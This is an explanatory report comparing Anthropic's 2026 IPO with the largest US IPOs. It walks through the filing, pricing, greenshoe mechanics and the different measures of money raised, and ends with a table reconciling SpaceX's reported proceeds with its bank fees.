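# Anthropic's 2026 IPO compared with the largest US IPOs

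## What Anthropic sold, and how an IPO works

In November 2026 the artificial intelligence company Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. The plan that Anthropic (2026) published on 10 November would have raised up to $64.4 billion, not counting extra shares that the banks running the sale could choose to buy. That would have made it the second-largest US IPO, behind that of the rocket company SpaceX, which had raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic then added shares and set a higher price. By the time the sale closed on 20 November, investors had paid $93.5 billion, more than in any previous IPO.

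Anthropic was founded in 2021 and makes the Claude family of AI models, according to NHPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

### From private draft to public prospectus

Before selling shares to the US public, a company must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, unless an exemption applies. It usually registers on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, the risks and the terms of the sale. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a staff guide for ordinary investors, notes that a newly public company typically has no earlier public reports, so the prospectus is often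 a buyer's only source of information about it.

A company can keep the first draft of its S-1 private. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted one. The announcement gave no price or number of shares and did not commit the company to an IPO. The draft gave Anthropic "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. The law firm Hunton's *SEC Expands Nonpublic Review Process for All Companies Intending to Issue Securities* explains that a company using this process can correct its disclosures in response to SEC comments and put off public scrutiny until it is ready to sell. Congress created this route in 2012 for companies with modest revenue, and the SEC staff opened it to every IPO in 2017, which allowed a company as large as Anthropic to use it. A search of the SEC's public database on 6 September, recorded in the investor guide *Anthropic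 IPO Preview*, found no S-1 from Anthropic since the start of August. No public document yet named the exchange, the banks or the amount.

During the review, SEC staff look for disclosures that are unclear, incomplete or break the rules, and the company often revises the prospectus in response. The staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after clearing the offering to publish the staff's comment letters, so it cannot publish Anthropic's before mid-December 2026.

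Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, a company that submits draft S-1s confidentially must publish its S-1 and those drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. The SEC relaxed other parts of the procedure in March 2025 but kept this one, as KPMG's *SEC to spur capital formation with new accommodations* (2025) confirms. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and began marketing on 10 November, exactly 15 days later, which is the shortest gap the rule allows.

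### Finding a price

During the marketing period, called the roadshow, the company and its underwriters, the investment banks that manage and sell the offering, present the shares to investors, answer questions and find out how much each might buy. Schwab's *IPO Basics* describes the main audience as institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Its roadshow included a video in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of a possible "age of miracles" and of the need to manage AI's risks carefully.

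Investors need some idea of the price before they can respond, so the company publishes a price range, the lowest and highest price per share that it tells them to expect. Anthropic's range was $70 to $78, which valued the 825 million shares on offer at between $57.8 billion and $64.4 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, relays a Reuters account that a law firm sent the banks a document with the wrong range and share figures the night before the launch, then told them to ignore it. The correct filing reached the banks at about two in the morning, and they had several hours to approve it.

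The banks collect investors' responses in an order book, which lists how many shares each investor wants and at what price. Suppose a company is selling 100 shares. Investors want 120 of them at any price up to $12, and another 180 if the price is $10 or less. At $12, the banks can sell all 100 shares, with orders for only 20 more. At $10, they have orders for 300 shares and must decide how many each investor gets.

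The best price depends on whose interest comes first. The company raises more money at $12. The banks also benefit from a high price because their fee is typically a percentage of it, but they have to please the clients who buy the shares, who want a low price. A price below what the market would bear makes the shares easier to sell and leaves room for a jump on the first day, though the company may then regret having sold too cheaply. The banks recommend a price based on the order book and their own valuation of the business, but the company makes the final decision and can choose a price outside the range. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83, five dollars above the top of its range, and sold 980 million shares. The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, which a company needs to complete its sale.

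Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. Investors who had been allotted shares by the banks paid $83 a share. Everyone else bought in the market, where the shares opened at $111.50, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026). The extra $28.50 went to whoever was selling the share, not to Anthropic. Later price changes affect the company's market value but not the amount it raised in the IPO.

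A debut is usually measured by its first-day return, the percentage change from the IPO price to the first closing price. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026), a return of 17.1%. Few of a company's shares can be traded at this stage, because founders, employees and early investors commonly sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a fixed time, typically 180 days. According to the SEC bulletin, this scarcity can sharply raise the price of a sought-after share, and the price may drop when the lock-up ends and many more shares become available at once.

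The final step is the closing, when the buyers pay for the new shares and receive them. Anthropic's IPO closed on 20 November, so the company received its money a day after public trading began.

### What the figures count

News reports give several dollar figures for the same IPO. The headline figure is usually gross proceeds, which is the number of shares sold times the IPO price, before subtracting the banks' fees and other expenses and regardless of who receives the money. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported 1,127 million shares sold at $83 each, or $93.5 billion. According to Dina, the banks' fees came to more than $500 million, which is well under one percent of the gross proceeds.

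Anthropic did not receive all of that $93.5 billion. An IPO can include new shares, which the company creates and sells to raise money for itself, and existing shares, which earlier owners sell. These owners, called selling stockholders, keep the money from their shares. Most large IPOs consist only of new shares. Anthropic's consisted almost entirely of new shares, which the company sold for $91.6 billion, while existing owners sold 23.6 million shares for about $2 billion. The distinction matters more when existing owners sell most of the shares, because the company then receives less than half of the total.

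Anthropic also sold shares in a private placement on the same day as the IPO and at the same price of $83. A private placement is a sale to investors the company chooses, without the public registration described above. Seven technology companies bought 313 million shares this way for $26 billion. All the shares sold at the closing came to $119.5 billion, but the size of the IPO excludes the privately placed shares because the public could not buy them. Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion from the two sales, before fees.

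Unlike the money raised, a company's value is the price of one share multiplied by all its shares, including the great majority not sold in the IPO. Undiluted value counts the shares that exist now. Fully diluted value also counts the shares that would be created by stock options and restricted stock, two common forms of pay at technology companies. For example, a company with 1,000 shares at $10, whose employees could receive another 100, has an undiluted value of $10,000 and a fully diluted value of $11,000.

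Reports often don't specify which of the two figures they use. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the headline without specifying which it was. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing the news site Axios, identified the same $1.5 trillion as the fully diluted figure, which implies roughly 18 billion shares at $83 each. Analysts often compare a company's value with its run-rate revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year, so sales of $1 billion in a month become a run rate of $12 billion. Actual revenue for the year may differ.

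### The greenshoe, and why an IPO has two sizes

Even gross proceeds can have two values for one IPO, depending on whether they include shares sold through the greenshoe. The greenshoe, formally the over-allotment option, lets the banks buy extra shares at the IPO price for a limited time. These are usually capped at 15% of the base offering, which is the shares sold at pricing. Anthropic's greenshoe ran for 30 days and covered 147 million shares, exactly 15% of its base offering of 980 million.

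The arrangement starts with the banks selling more shares than they have. For example, in an IPO of 100 shares at $10 each, ignoring fees, the banks sell 115 shares to investors for $1,150 and buy 100 from the company for $1,000. They then have $150 in cash and owe 15 shares, which is called a short position.

| | Price rises to $12 | Price falls to $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the banks get the missing 15 shares | From the company, at $10 | In the market, at $8 |
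| What they pay for them | $150 | $120 |
| Shares the company has sold in the end | 115 | 100 |
| Gross proceeds of the IPO | $1,150 | $1,000 |

If the price goes up, buying 15 shares in the market would cost $180, and the banks would lose $30. The option protects them from that loss, and without it they could hardly risk selling the extra shares. If the price goes down, they let the option lapse and buy in the market, where shares are cheaper. Their purchases support the price by adding demand when others want to sell. The banks may also buy some shares from the company and some in the market. They owe only 15 shares in total, so the support is limited, and the SEC bulletin cautions that a price may fall well below the IPO price once the support ends.

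For Anthropic, the sum was $12.2 billion, or 147 million shares at $83 each. Morgan Stanley was the stabilization agent, responsible for any such buying on the group's behalf. It had little time to do so, because on 20 November, two days into the 30-day period, Anthropic announced that the banks had bought all the extra shares from the company (Basil, 2026, *Anthropic IPO haul rises to $93.5 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe*, Reuters). This was the natural choice, since the shares had closed the day before at $14.17 more than the banks would pay Anthropic for them.

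The early exercise was less welcome to investors. The price was already falling, and later that day it came within five cents of $83, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut* (2026). With their debt settled, the banks no longer had that reason to buy shares, though EconoTimes notes that they were still free to do so. In Dina's report, a former capital markets chief at Bank of America called the early exercise "somewhat opportunistic". Fees do not explain the banks' haste, because Anthropic and SpaceX had both negotiated to pay their banks nothing on the greenshoe shares, according to Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida.

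The company in the example therefore had a $1,000 IPO on the day it set its price, but the total could later rise to $1,150. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's wire report *Anthropic* likewise gives two figures for Anthropic's IPO, $81.3 billion at pricing and $93.5 billion after the greenshoe added $12.2 billion. The first is the base offering, and the second is the total offering, which includes the greenshoe shares the banks bought. At the top of the range, the 10 November plan would have raised $64.4 billion, or $74 billion with a full greenshoe. Either measure is valid, but a comparison has to use the same one for both companies. SpaceX's $75 billion is a base offering, so the comparable Anthropic figure is $81.3 billion.

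## How the planned $64.4 billion became $93.5 billion

The headline figure for Anthropic's IPO rose by $29.2 billion between the plan of 10 November and the closing on 20 November. About a third of that increase comes from counting the greenshoe, the underwriters' option to buy extra shares, only in the final figure. Anthropic's published plan already allowed for a greenshoe of 123.75 million shares, which would have brought the planned total to $74.0 billion. The rest of the increase, from $74.0 billion to $93.5 billion, came from selling more shares at a higher price.

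| Stage | Shares (millions) | Price per share | Shares times price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft sent to banks and withdrawn, 9 November | 866.7 | $80 (top of range) | $69.3 billion |
| Published plan, 10 November, base offering | 825 | $78 (top of range) | $64.35 billion |
| Published plan with full greenshoe | 948.75 | $78 (top of range) | $74.0 billion |
| Final terms, 18 November, base offering | 980 | $83 | $81.34 billion |
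| Total offering at closing, 20 November | 1,127 | $83 | $93.5 billion |
| Total offering plus private placement | 1,440 | $83 | $119.5 billion |

The extra shares raised more money than the higher price did. Including the greenshoe in both the planned and final totals, the IPO grew by 178 million shares, which would have brought in $13.9 billion at $78 each. The additional $5 on each of the 1,127 million shares brought in another $5.6 billion. Existing owners sold the same number of shares as planned, so all the money from the added shares went to Anthropic.

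Most of the added shares were in the base offering, which grew from 825 million to 980 million shares. The greenshoe grew in proportion, to 147 million. SEC Rule 462(b) lets a company cover a late increase by filing a short second registration statement. Anthropic filed one on 18 November, the day it set the price, and it took effect immediately. The private placement stayed at $26 billion. Its seven buyers had agreed to spend that amount at whatever the IPO price turned out to be, so they received 313 million shares at the higher price instead of 333 million at $78.

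A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), gives the base offering as $81.31 billion, but 980 million shares at $83 each come to $81.34 billion, the figure used in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about* (Tully, 2026). The difference is too small to affect any comparison.

### From $2 trillion to a range of $70 to $78

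Even the final $93.5 billion fell short of earlier talk of a raise of up to $100 billion, mentioned in an AFP report, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Targets Valuation of Up To $1.4 Trillion For Blockbuster IPO* (2026). In late September, guidance to investors pointed to a valuation close to $2 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion fully diluted shares, so $2 trillion would have meant about $111 a share if that valuation was also fully diluted.

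The first setback came in October, when Anthropic gave investors third-quarter revenue figures that implied growth had slowed. Revenue had risen 47% from the previous quarter, compared with 144% in the spring. That was still very fast, but a valuation of $2 trillion depended on growth continuing for years. The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* suggested that the company had waited too long to go public and that the slowdown would probably limit its value. Anthropic was still seeking a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion on 3 November, according to *Anthropic's third quarter results* (Shao, 2026).

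The US midterm elections were held the same day, and the Democrats made large gains. Investors feared that the new Congress would regulate AI more strictly and scrutinise data centre construction more closely. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had its largest one-day fall in 19 months, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that the index lost 5.5% over the week and nearly $2.5 trillion of market value in a single session.

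Data centres were a particular weakness for Anthropic. It had committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, much of it in facilities that other companies had yet to build. Some of those companies depended on borrowed money, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that if financing dried up, the capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Credit was already getting harder to find. *史上最大AI IPO遇乌龙* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that rising interest rates had hit the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and that several AI infrastructure companies had postponed or withdrawn their listings.

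Nvidia, which makes many of the chips Anthropic uses, had agreed to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the private placement. Nvidia's board then opened an investigation after reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's shares fell more than 4% on 9 November, the day before Anthropic began its roadshow.

By then investors were discussing a valuation of $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion for Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026), which draws on reports by Bloomberg and Reuters. Some thought $1.5 trillion was too high, and some doubted the roadshow would start that week.

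The draft that reached the banks that night gave a range of $70 to $80 a share. News reports rounded the offering to 867 million shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Withdraws IPO Draft With About $69.3 Billion in Potential Gross Proceeds* (2026) gives a more precise count of 866.7 million, which at $80 comes to the reported $69.3 billion. The banks learned from a second email that the pricing details were inaccurate, but not what was wrong with them, and Anthropic declined to comment. The published plan had a range of $70 to $78 and about 42 million fewer shares. According to Reuters, the two differed because a law firm had sent the banks the wrong document.

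The published range valued Anthropic at $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion on a fully diluted basis. The midpoint was slightly above the upper end of what investors had been discussing, but about a third below the $2 trillion figure from late September.

### Nearly $500 billion of orders

Orders came in quickly once the roadshow began. On 11 November, one day into the roadshow, *Anthropic sets a $1.4 trillion IPO target* (Estrada, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the bankers were already considering a price above the range. A day or so later, people familiar with the sale told Bloomberg that investors had ordered about six times the shares available (*Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources*, The Straits Times, 2026). By 16 November, orders were close to seven times the shares available, ahead of demand for SpaceX's shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO orders near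 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*).

On 17 November the banks stopped taking orders at 4 p.m. in New York. Several investors had each asked for $10 billion or more, and Anthropic was telling investors to expect a price at or above the top of the range, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026). Orders totaled nearly $500 billion, including about $400 billion from institutions and close to $100 billion from individuals, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (2026). The total was almost eight times the $64.35 billion Anthropic had planned to raise and about six times the enlarged base offering.

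The $500 billion in orders for Anthropic's stock was more than investors were ready to spend. Orders in an IPO are not binding until the company sets the price, and fund managers who expect to receive only part of their order ask for more than they want. Anthropic's bankers told prospective investors that existing backers would come first and that some buyers would get fewer shares than they expected, so a fund that wanted $1 billion of stock could sensibly ask for several times that amount.

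Kedrosky (2026), in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*, calls oversubscription a marketing statistic that the banks largely manufacture. The banks help choose the size and price, collect the orders, decide who gets shares and then leak the result. Kedrosky once put in an order for the whole of Facebook's IPO, which illustrates how little an order can commit an investor to. His extreme case is Unitree, a Chinese robotics company that listed in August 2026. Individual investors ordered 5,526 times the shares available to them. Within a week the price had fallen 46% from its opening high, though it was still almost four times the IPO price.

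The research he cites gives more mixed results. It covers 256 Hong Kong IPOs between 1993 and 1997, grouped by how heavily investors had subscribed. Shares in the most heavily subscribed group rose an average of 60% on their first day, while those in the least subscribed group fell 6.7%. Over the following year, the first group lost 11.3% and the second gained 24.8%. Heavy orders were therefore a poor guide to a company's long-run value but a good guide to whether its shares would jump at the start, which is mainly what a bank needs to know when it sets an IPO price.

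How much real demand Anthropic's orders represented also depends on how much investors padded them. If investors had asked, on average, for three times what they wanted, real demand would have been about $167 billion, twice the enlarged offering. At six times, it would barely have covered the offering. The order total alone can't distinguish between these cases, and it gives little indication of how many investors would have stayed at a higher price.

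Ehsan puts more weight on what the banks did with the orders. They added 155 million shares and raised the price above the range. Banks usually do both only when they expect demand to last beyond the first trade. This is better evidence because the banks would have faced angry clients if they were wrong, but it isn't proof. Facebook's banks also raised both the price and the number of shares in 2012, and the stock fell below its IPO price on the second day of trading.

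Anthropic could probably have charged more than $83 a share. The IPO researcher Jay Ritter measures underpricing by the money "left on the table", which is the gap between the IPO price and the first day's close multiplied by the number of shares sold. Tully puts the total at roughly $20 billion, counting the base offering, the greenshoe and the private placement. He suggests that Anthropic would have raised that money in a Dutch auction, in which investors' bids determine a single price for all the shares. That assumes investors would have bought all 1.4 billion shares at the first day's close, when only a fraction of them traded that day. The price fell to about $83 the next day, and measured against that price, Anthropic left almost nothing on the table.

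### A lower value or a low opening price

The final price was above the range, so the range was too low in at least one sense. When Anthropic published the range, commentators disagreed about why it was lower than expected. One view was that the company had become less valuable. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote Bank, called the range "a reassessment of Anthropic's value" in Inquisitr's *Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). She thought investors were no longer looking only at revenue growth, but also at the spending needed to sustain it. Aman Verjee of Practical Venture Capital made a similar point in Forlini's *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX* (2026). He said that the cost of computing and slower growth had made buyers hesitate, and that election results in states with many planned data centres, such as Texas, Georgia and Ohio,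 had further reduced enthusiasm.

The other view was that Anthropic had chosen a low range to attract orders. Some companies do this because they expect demand to raise the price, and Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique told Reuters that a low starting point lets investors "bid up" the IPO. Darian Shirazi of the venture capital firm Gradient thought Anthropic wanted good publicity. He argued that an IPO priced as high as possible leaves little room for excitement, and that one that falls after pricing can bring months of bad press. In a note to investors on 10 November, the analyst Dan Ives recommended that Anthropic start at an undiluted value of about $1 trillion and move towards $1.2 trillion if orders allowed. Anthropic ended at about $1.1 trillion.

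These explanations are compatible because they apply to different parts of the gap. The top of the range was about $590 billion below September's $2 trillion, and the final price recovered only about $90 billion of that. If the whole discount had been a tactic, nearly $500 billion of orders should have let Anthropic recover much more. Most of the fall is easier to explain by slower growth, expensive computing and investors marking down every company connected with AI.

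The last $5, however, does look like a tactic. The bankers were considering a higher price a day after publishing the range, before they could have learned much from the roadshow. Huang had left Nvidia by 13 November, and AI stocks were still under pressure when Anthropic set its price, so a market recovery probably doesn't explain the increase.

Some evidence suggests that the discount was larger than $5. On 17 November, traders on the platform Liquid were betting that Anthropic would be worth $1.7 trillion, or about $94 a share if they were counting all the diluted shares. The first public trade two days later, at $111.50, matched the old $2 trillion figure almost exactly, but that price did not last a day. Some buyers were willing to pay it for the few shares then on sale, which is different from finding buyers for 980 million shares at once. Varun Datta of Truth Ventures thought even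 the published range left little room for a higher price because it already reflected much of Anthropic's future success.

### First ranges and final prices in other large IPOs

In the largest US IPOs, companies often set a final price above the range they first gave investors, as Alibaba, Facebook, General Motors and Visa all did.

| IPO | First range | Final price | Final price compared with top of first range | Change in shares in base offering |
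|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | $70 to $78 | $83 | 6.4% higher | 19% more |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $135 (single price) | $135 | Same | None |
| Alibaba, 2014 | $60 to $66 | $68 | 3.0% higher | None |
| Facebook, 2012 | $28 to $35 | $38 | 8.6% higher | 25% more |
| General Motors, 2010 | $26 to $29 | $33 | 13.8% higher | 31% more |
| Visa, 2008 | $37 to $42 | $44 | 4.8% higher | None |

Anthropic's increase was in the middle of this group. General Motors and Facebook raised both their prices and their share counts by more. Visa and Alibaba raised their prices by less and sold the number of shares they had planned. Comparing the final price with the midpoint of the range is a useful second measure, because a company with a wide range can raise its price further without leaving it. Anthropic's final price was 12% above the midpoint, close to Visa's 11% and well below the roughly 20% at Facebook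 and General Motors.

Alibaba, Facebook and General Motors each published a second, higher range during the roadshow, which let investors adjust their orders, and then sold at the top of it. Facebook raised its range to $34 to $38 three days before trading began. Visa and Anthropic kept their original ranges and went above them only when they set the final price. Anthropic still gave investors some warning on the last day for orders, when it guided them towards the top of the range or higher.

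SpaceX began its roadshow in June with a fixed price of $135 a share instead of a range, a break with Wall Street custom described in CNA's *SpaceX sets US$135 price for blockbuster IPO, upending Wall Street convention* (2026). The research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half the $1.75 trillion the company sought, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Roadshow Launches at Fixed Price* (2026). *SpaceX Prices About 555.56 Mln Shares At $135/shr In IPO* (2026) confirms that SpaceX still sold 555.56 million shares at $135.

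With a fixed price, buyers know exactly what they will pay, but the company can't charge more if orders are strong. Anthropic used a price range, which allowed it to add $5. The first-day returns were still similar, at 19.2% for SpaceX and 17.1% for Anthropic, so the range did not bring Anthropic's IPO price much closer to the price at which its shares first traded.

The group overrepresents offerings that met strong demand, because a company that raises its price and sells more shares is more likely to end up among the largest IPOs, while one that meets weak demand may cut its terms or withdraw. Uber, the ride-hailing company, sold its shares at $45 in 2019, near the bottom of a range of $44 to $50. Among the most successful offerings, Anthropic's increase was ordinary in percentage terms but stood out in dollars. Its base offering grew by $17.0 billion between the top of the range and the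 final terms, more than the $16.0 billion Facebook raised in its entire IPO.

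## The ranking by money raised

Anthropic's IPO raised more money than any other on a US exchange, whether or not the greenshoe is counted. SpaceX's is second on both measures. Every earlier US IPO raised less than a third as much as either of them.

The base offerings below come from *All Time Largest U.S. IPOs by Deal Size*, a ranking by the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital. The ranking leaves out greenshoes, the extra shares that banks can buy in an IPO. The last column adds the extra shares they bought. A dash means the ranking gives only a base offering.

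| Offering | Priced | Exchange | IPO price | Base offering | Total offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, outcome | 18 November 2026 | Nasdaq | $83 | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |
| SpaceX | 11 June 2026 | Nasdaq | $135 | $75.0 billion | $86.25 billion |
| Anthropic, plan of 10 November | Not priced | Nasdaq | $78 (top of range) | $64.4 billion | $74.0 billion |
| SK Hynix (already listed in Seoul) | 9 July 2026 | Nasdaq | – | $26.5 billion | – |
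| Alibaba | 18 September 2014 | NYSE | $68 | $21.8 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Visa | 18 March 2008 | NYSE | $44 | $17.9 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Enel | 1 November 1999 | NYSE, Milan | €4.30 | $16.5 billion | – |
| Facebook | 17 May 2012 | Nasdaq | $38 | $16.0 billion | $16.0 billion |
| General Motors | 17 November 2010 | NYSE | $33 | $15.8 billion | $18.1 billion |
| Deutsche Telekom | 17 November 1996 | NYSE, Frankfurt | $18.89 | $13.0 billion | – |
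| Rivian | 9 November 2021 | Nasdaq | $78 | $11.9 billion | $13.7 billion |
| AT&T Wireless | 26 April 2000 | NYSE | $29.50 | $10.6 billion | – |

SpaceX's base offering raised more than the $72.1 billion that Alibaba, Visa, Enel and Facebook raised combined. The lower part of the ranking has changed little in years. In an older list, Kiplinger's *The 25 Biggest U.S. IPOs of All Time*, the investment firm Blackstone was 25th with the $4.1 billion it raised in 2007. The warehouse owner Lineage is now 25th with $4.4 billion.

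Kiplinger took most of its data from Renaissance Capital, so the agreement between the two lists is not independent confirmation. Multiplying shares by price is a better check, and it reproduces the base figures for the older IPOs. Visa sold 406 million shares at $44, or $17.86 billion, Alibaba sold 320.1 million at $68, or $21.77 billion, and General Motors sold 478 million at $33, or $15.77 billion. Fortune's *These are the 7 biggest U.S. IPOs ever* (2014), published a month after Alibaba's IPO, likewise gives $15.8 billion for General Motors and $13 billion for Deutsche Telekom.

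The totals include the extra shares that the banks bought through the greenshoe. Visa's banks bought 40.6 million, Alibaba's 48 million and General Motors' 71.7 million. Facebook's banks did not use the greenshoe because its shares soon fell below the IPO price, so they covered their extra sales by buying shares in the market. Facebook's total is therefore the same as its base offering, and General Motors ranks below it by base offering but above it by total.

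Anthropic's plan of 10 November would have ranked second by either measure. Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* put the offering at about $61 billion, the value of 825 million shares at $74, the middle of the range. To match SpaceX with that number of shares, Anthropic would have needed a price of almost $91. Even at the final price of $83, those shares would have raised only $68.5 billion. Anthropic passed SpaceX because it added shares. The new total of 980 million would have raised $76.4 billion even at $78.

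### Two days with two possible answers

On 18 November Anthropic's base offering of $81.3 billion passed SpaceX's $75 billion. SpaceX's total of $86.25 billion remained larger until 20 November, when Anthropic's total reached $93.5 billion.

News reports in those two days called Anthropic's IPO the largest ever. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report of 19 November carried by ABC News, compared Anthropic's base offering of 980 million shares at $83 with SpaceX's base offering of $75 billion. *Charting the world’s biggest IPOs as Anthropic overtakes SpaceX* (2026), an Al Jazeera explainer reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, could confuse readers because it gives $81.3 billion for Anthropic but notes that SpaceX's total had risen to $85.7 billion.

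The headline was still right, because nobody knew Anthropic's total on 19 November and the base offering was the only fair basis for comparison. The press had also ranked SpaceX by its base offering in June. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) noted that SpaceX already held the record before its banks bought the extra shares.

Anthropic's lead is 8.5% on either measure, because both companies had greenshoes of 15% of the base offering and their banks used them in full. If Anthropic's banks had bought no greenshoe shares, its total would have stayed at $81.3 billion, about $4.9 billion short of SpaceX's. They had to buy at least 59 million of the 147 million shares available to them for Anthropic to lead by total. They had good reason to buy, because the shares had closed their first day well above $83. If the price had fallen below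 $83 before the banks decided, SpaceX might still hold the record for total money raised.

Mixing base offerings with totals can also distort the size of a lead. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) described SpaceX's IPO as more than double Saudi Aramco's $29.4 billion listing of 2019, but this compared SpaceX's base offering with Aramco's total. The Motley Fool's *The biggest IPOs ever. And where Anthropic could land* (2026) used Aramco's base offering of $25.6 billion and put SpaceX's at nearly three times as much. Comparing the two totals gives the same ratio, about 2.9.

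Some lists of the "largest" IPOs don't rank them by money raised. Bankrate's *The 10 largest American IPOs of all time* (2025) ranks companies by their value at the IPO, and the smallest in its top ten was worth $54 billion. Visa raised more in its IPO than any other US company had before 2026, but Renaissance Capital puts its value at the time at $34 billion, too low for Bankrate's top ten. Ranking by company value would also put SpaceX ahead of Anthropic.

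### Which offerings count

SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, raised $26.5 billion on Nasdaq in July 2026. Its shares had traded in Seoul since the 1990s, so the offering was a US listing with a very large share sale rather than an IPO. Renaissance Capital, the Associated Press and Al Jazeera all nonetheless rank it third. Without it, Alibaba is third and remains the largest foreign company to hold its IPO in the US.

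Renaissance Capital seems to count a company's first offering on each exchange as an IPO. Its *All Time Largest Global IPOs by Deal Size* lists Alibaba twice, for New York in 2014 and for Hong Kong in 2019, where it raised $11.2 billion. This rule is usable for measuring how much new business an exchange attracts, but it lets one company have several IPOs.

AT&T Wireless is a borderline case too. AT&T had been listed for decades when it sold $10.6 billion of tracking stock, shares whose value was meant to follow its mobile phone business, but the sale was investors' first chance to buy a stake in that business alone. General Motors' 2010 offering was an IPO. The old carmaker had been listed for most of the twentieth century, but a new company took over its business in its 2009 bankruptcy, and that company had never sold shares to the public before.

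Enel, the Italian electricity company, and Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, both qualify because each listed its shares at home and in New York when it first sold them to the public. The amounts they raised include sales to buyers everywhere, not only in the US. Deutsche Telekom's $13.0 billion is the value of all 690 million shares in its base offering, most of which went to investors in Germany. A history of large IPOs published by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, describes Enel's offering as an "Italian privatization", and much of the demand did come from Italy.

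Counting only money from American buyers would sharply reduce the totals for both of these offerings, but that method would be hard to apply to the others. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) refers to prospectuses for investors in Canada, Europe, Australia and Japan. Counting the whole offering, as is usual, at least treats every company the same way.

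Aramco listed in Riyadh, so it belongs only in the world ranking. Renaissance Capital puts it fourth in the world, or third without SK Hynix. Anthropic and SpaceX lead that ranking as well. The order below them depends partly on whether to combine the listings of Chinese banks that went public in Hong Kong and Shanghai at about the same time. Renaissance Capital counts each listing separately. Combining them would give Agricultural Bank of China $19.2 billion and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China $19.1 billion, both more than Visa.

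General Motors' rank depends on whether its preferred stock is counted. In November 2010 it sold the public $4.35 billion of preferred stock, which paid a fixed dividend and would convert into common stock three years later, as well as the common stock in the table. With the greenshoes on both, the preferred stock raised $5.0 billion and the two offerings together raised $23.1 billion. That was more than Visa's total of $19.7 billion, and some reports at the time called GM's IPO the largest in history.

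Rankings usually leave out the preferred stock that General Motors sold alongside its IPO, because it had its own price and terms and investors could buy either the preferred or the common stock alone. There is a case for including it, because any investor could order it through a bank, which was not true of Anthropic's private placement. Anthropic leaves that placement out of its own $93.5 billion total. Anyone who counts General Motors' preferred stock should at least consider counting Anthropic's placement too, and leaving both out avoids the argument.

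### Why SpaceX reported $85.7 billion

The table gives SpaceX's total as $86.25 billion, although SpaceX and most news reports put it at $85.7 billion. The higher figure is the number of shares sold multiplied by the offer price. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) lists 555,555,555 shares at $135 each and a greenshoe of 83,333,333 more. Four days later, SpaceX confirmed in its closing announcement that the banks had bought all of the extra shares, for a total of 638,888,888. It reported "gross proceeds" of approximately $85.7 billion, about $550 million less than those shares would bring in at $135 each.

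Bank fees account for the difference. The fee was $0.90 a share, or $500 million, according to the cover of SpaceX's final prospectus, whose terms are reproduced in the orthogonal.info blog post *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). The banks charged nothing on the greenshoe shares, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the fee did not grow when they bought them.

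| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| 638,888,888 shares at $135 | $86,249,999,880 |
| Fee of $0.90 on 555,555,555 shares | about $500,000,000 |
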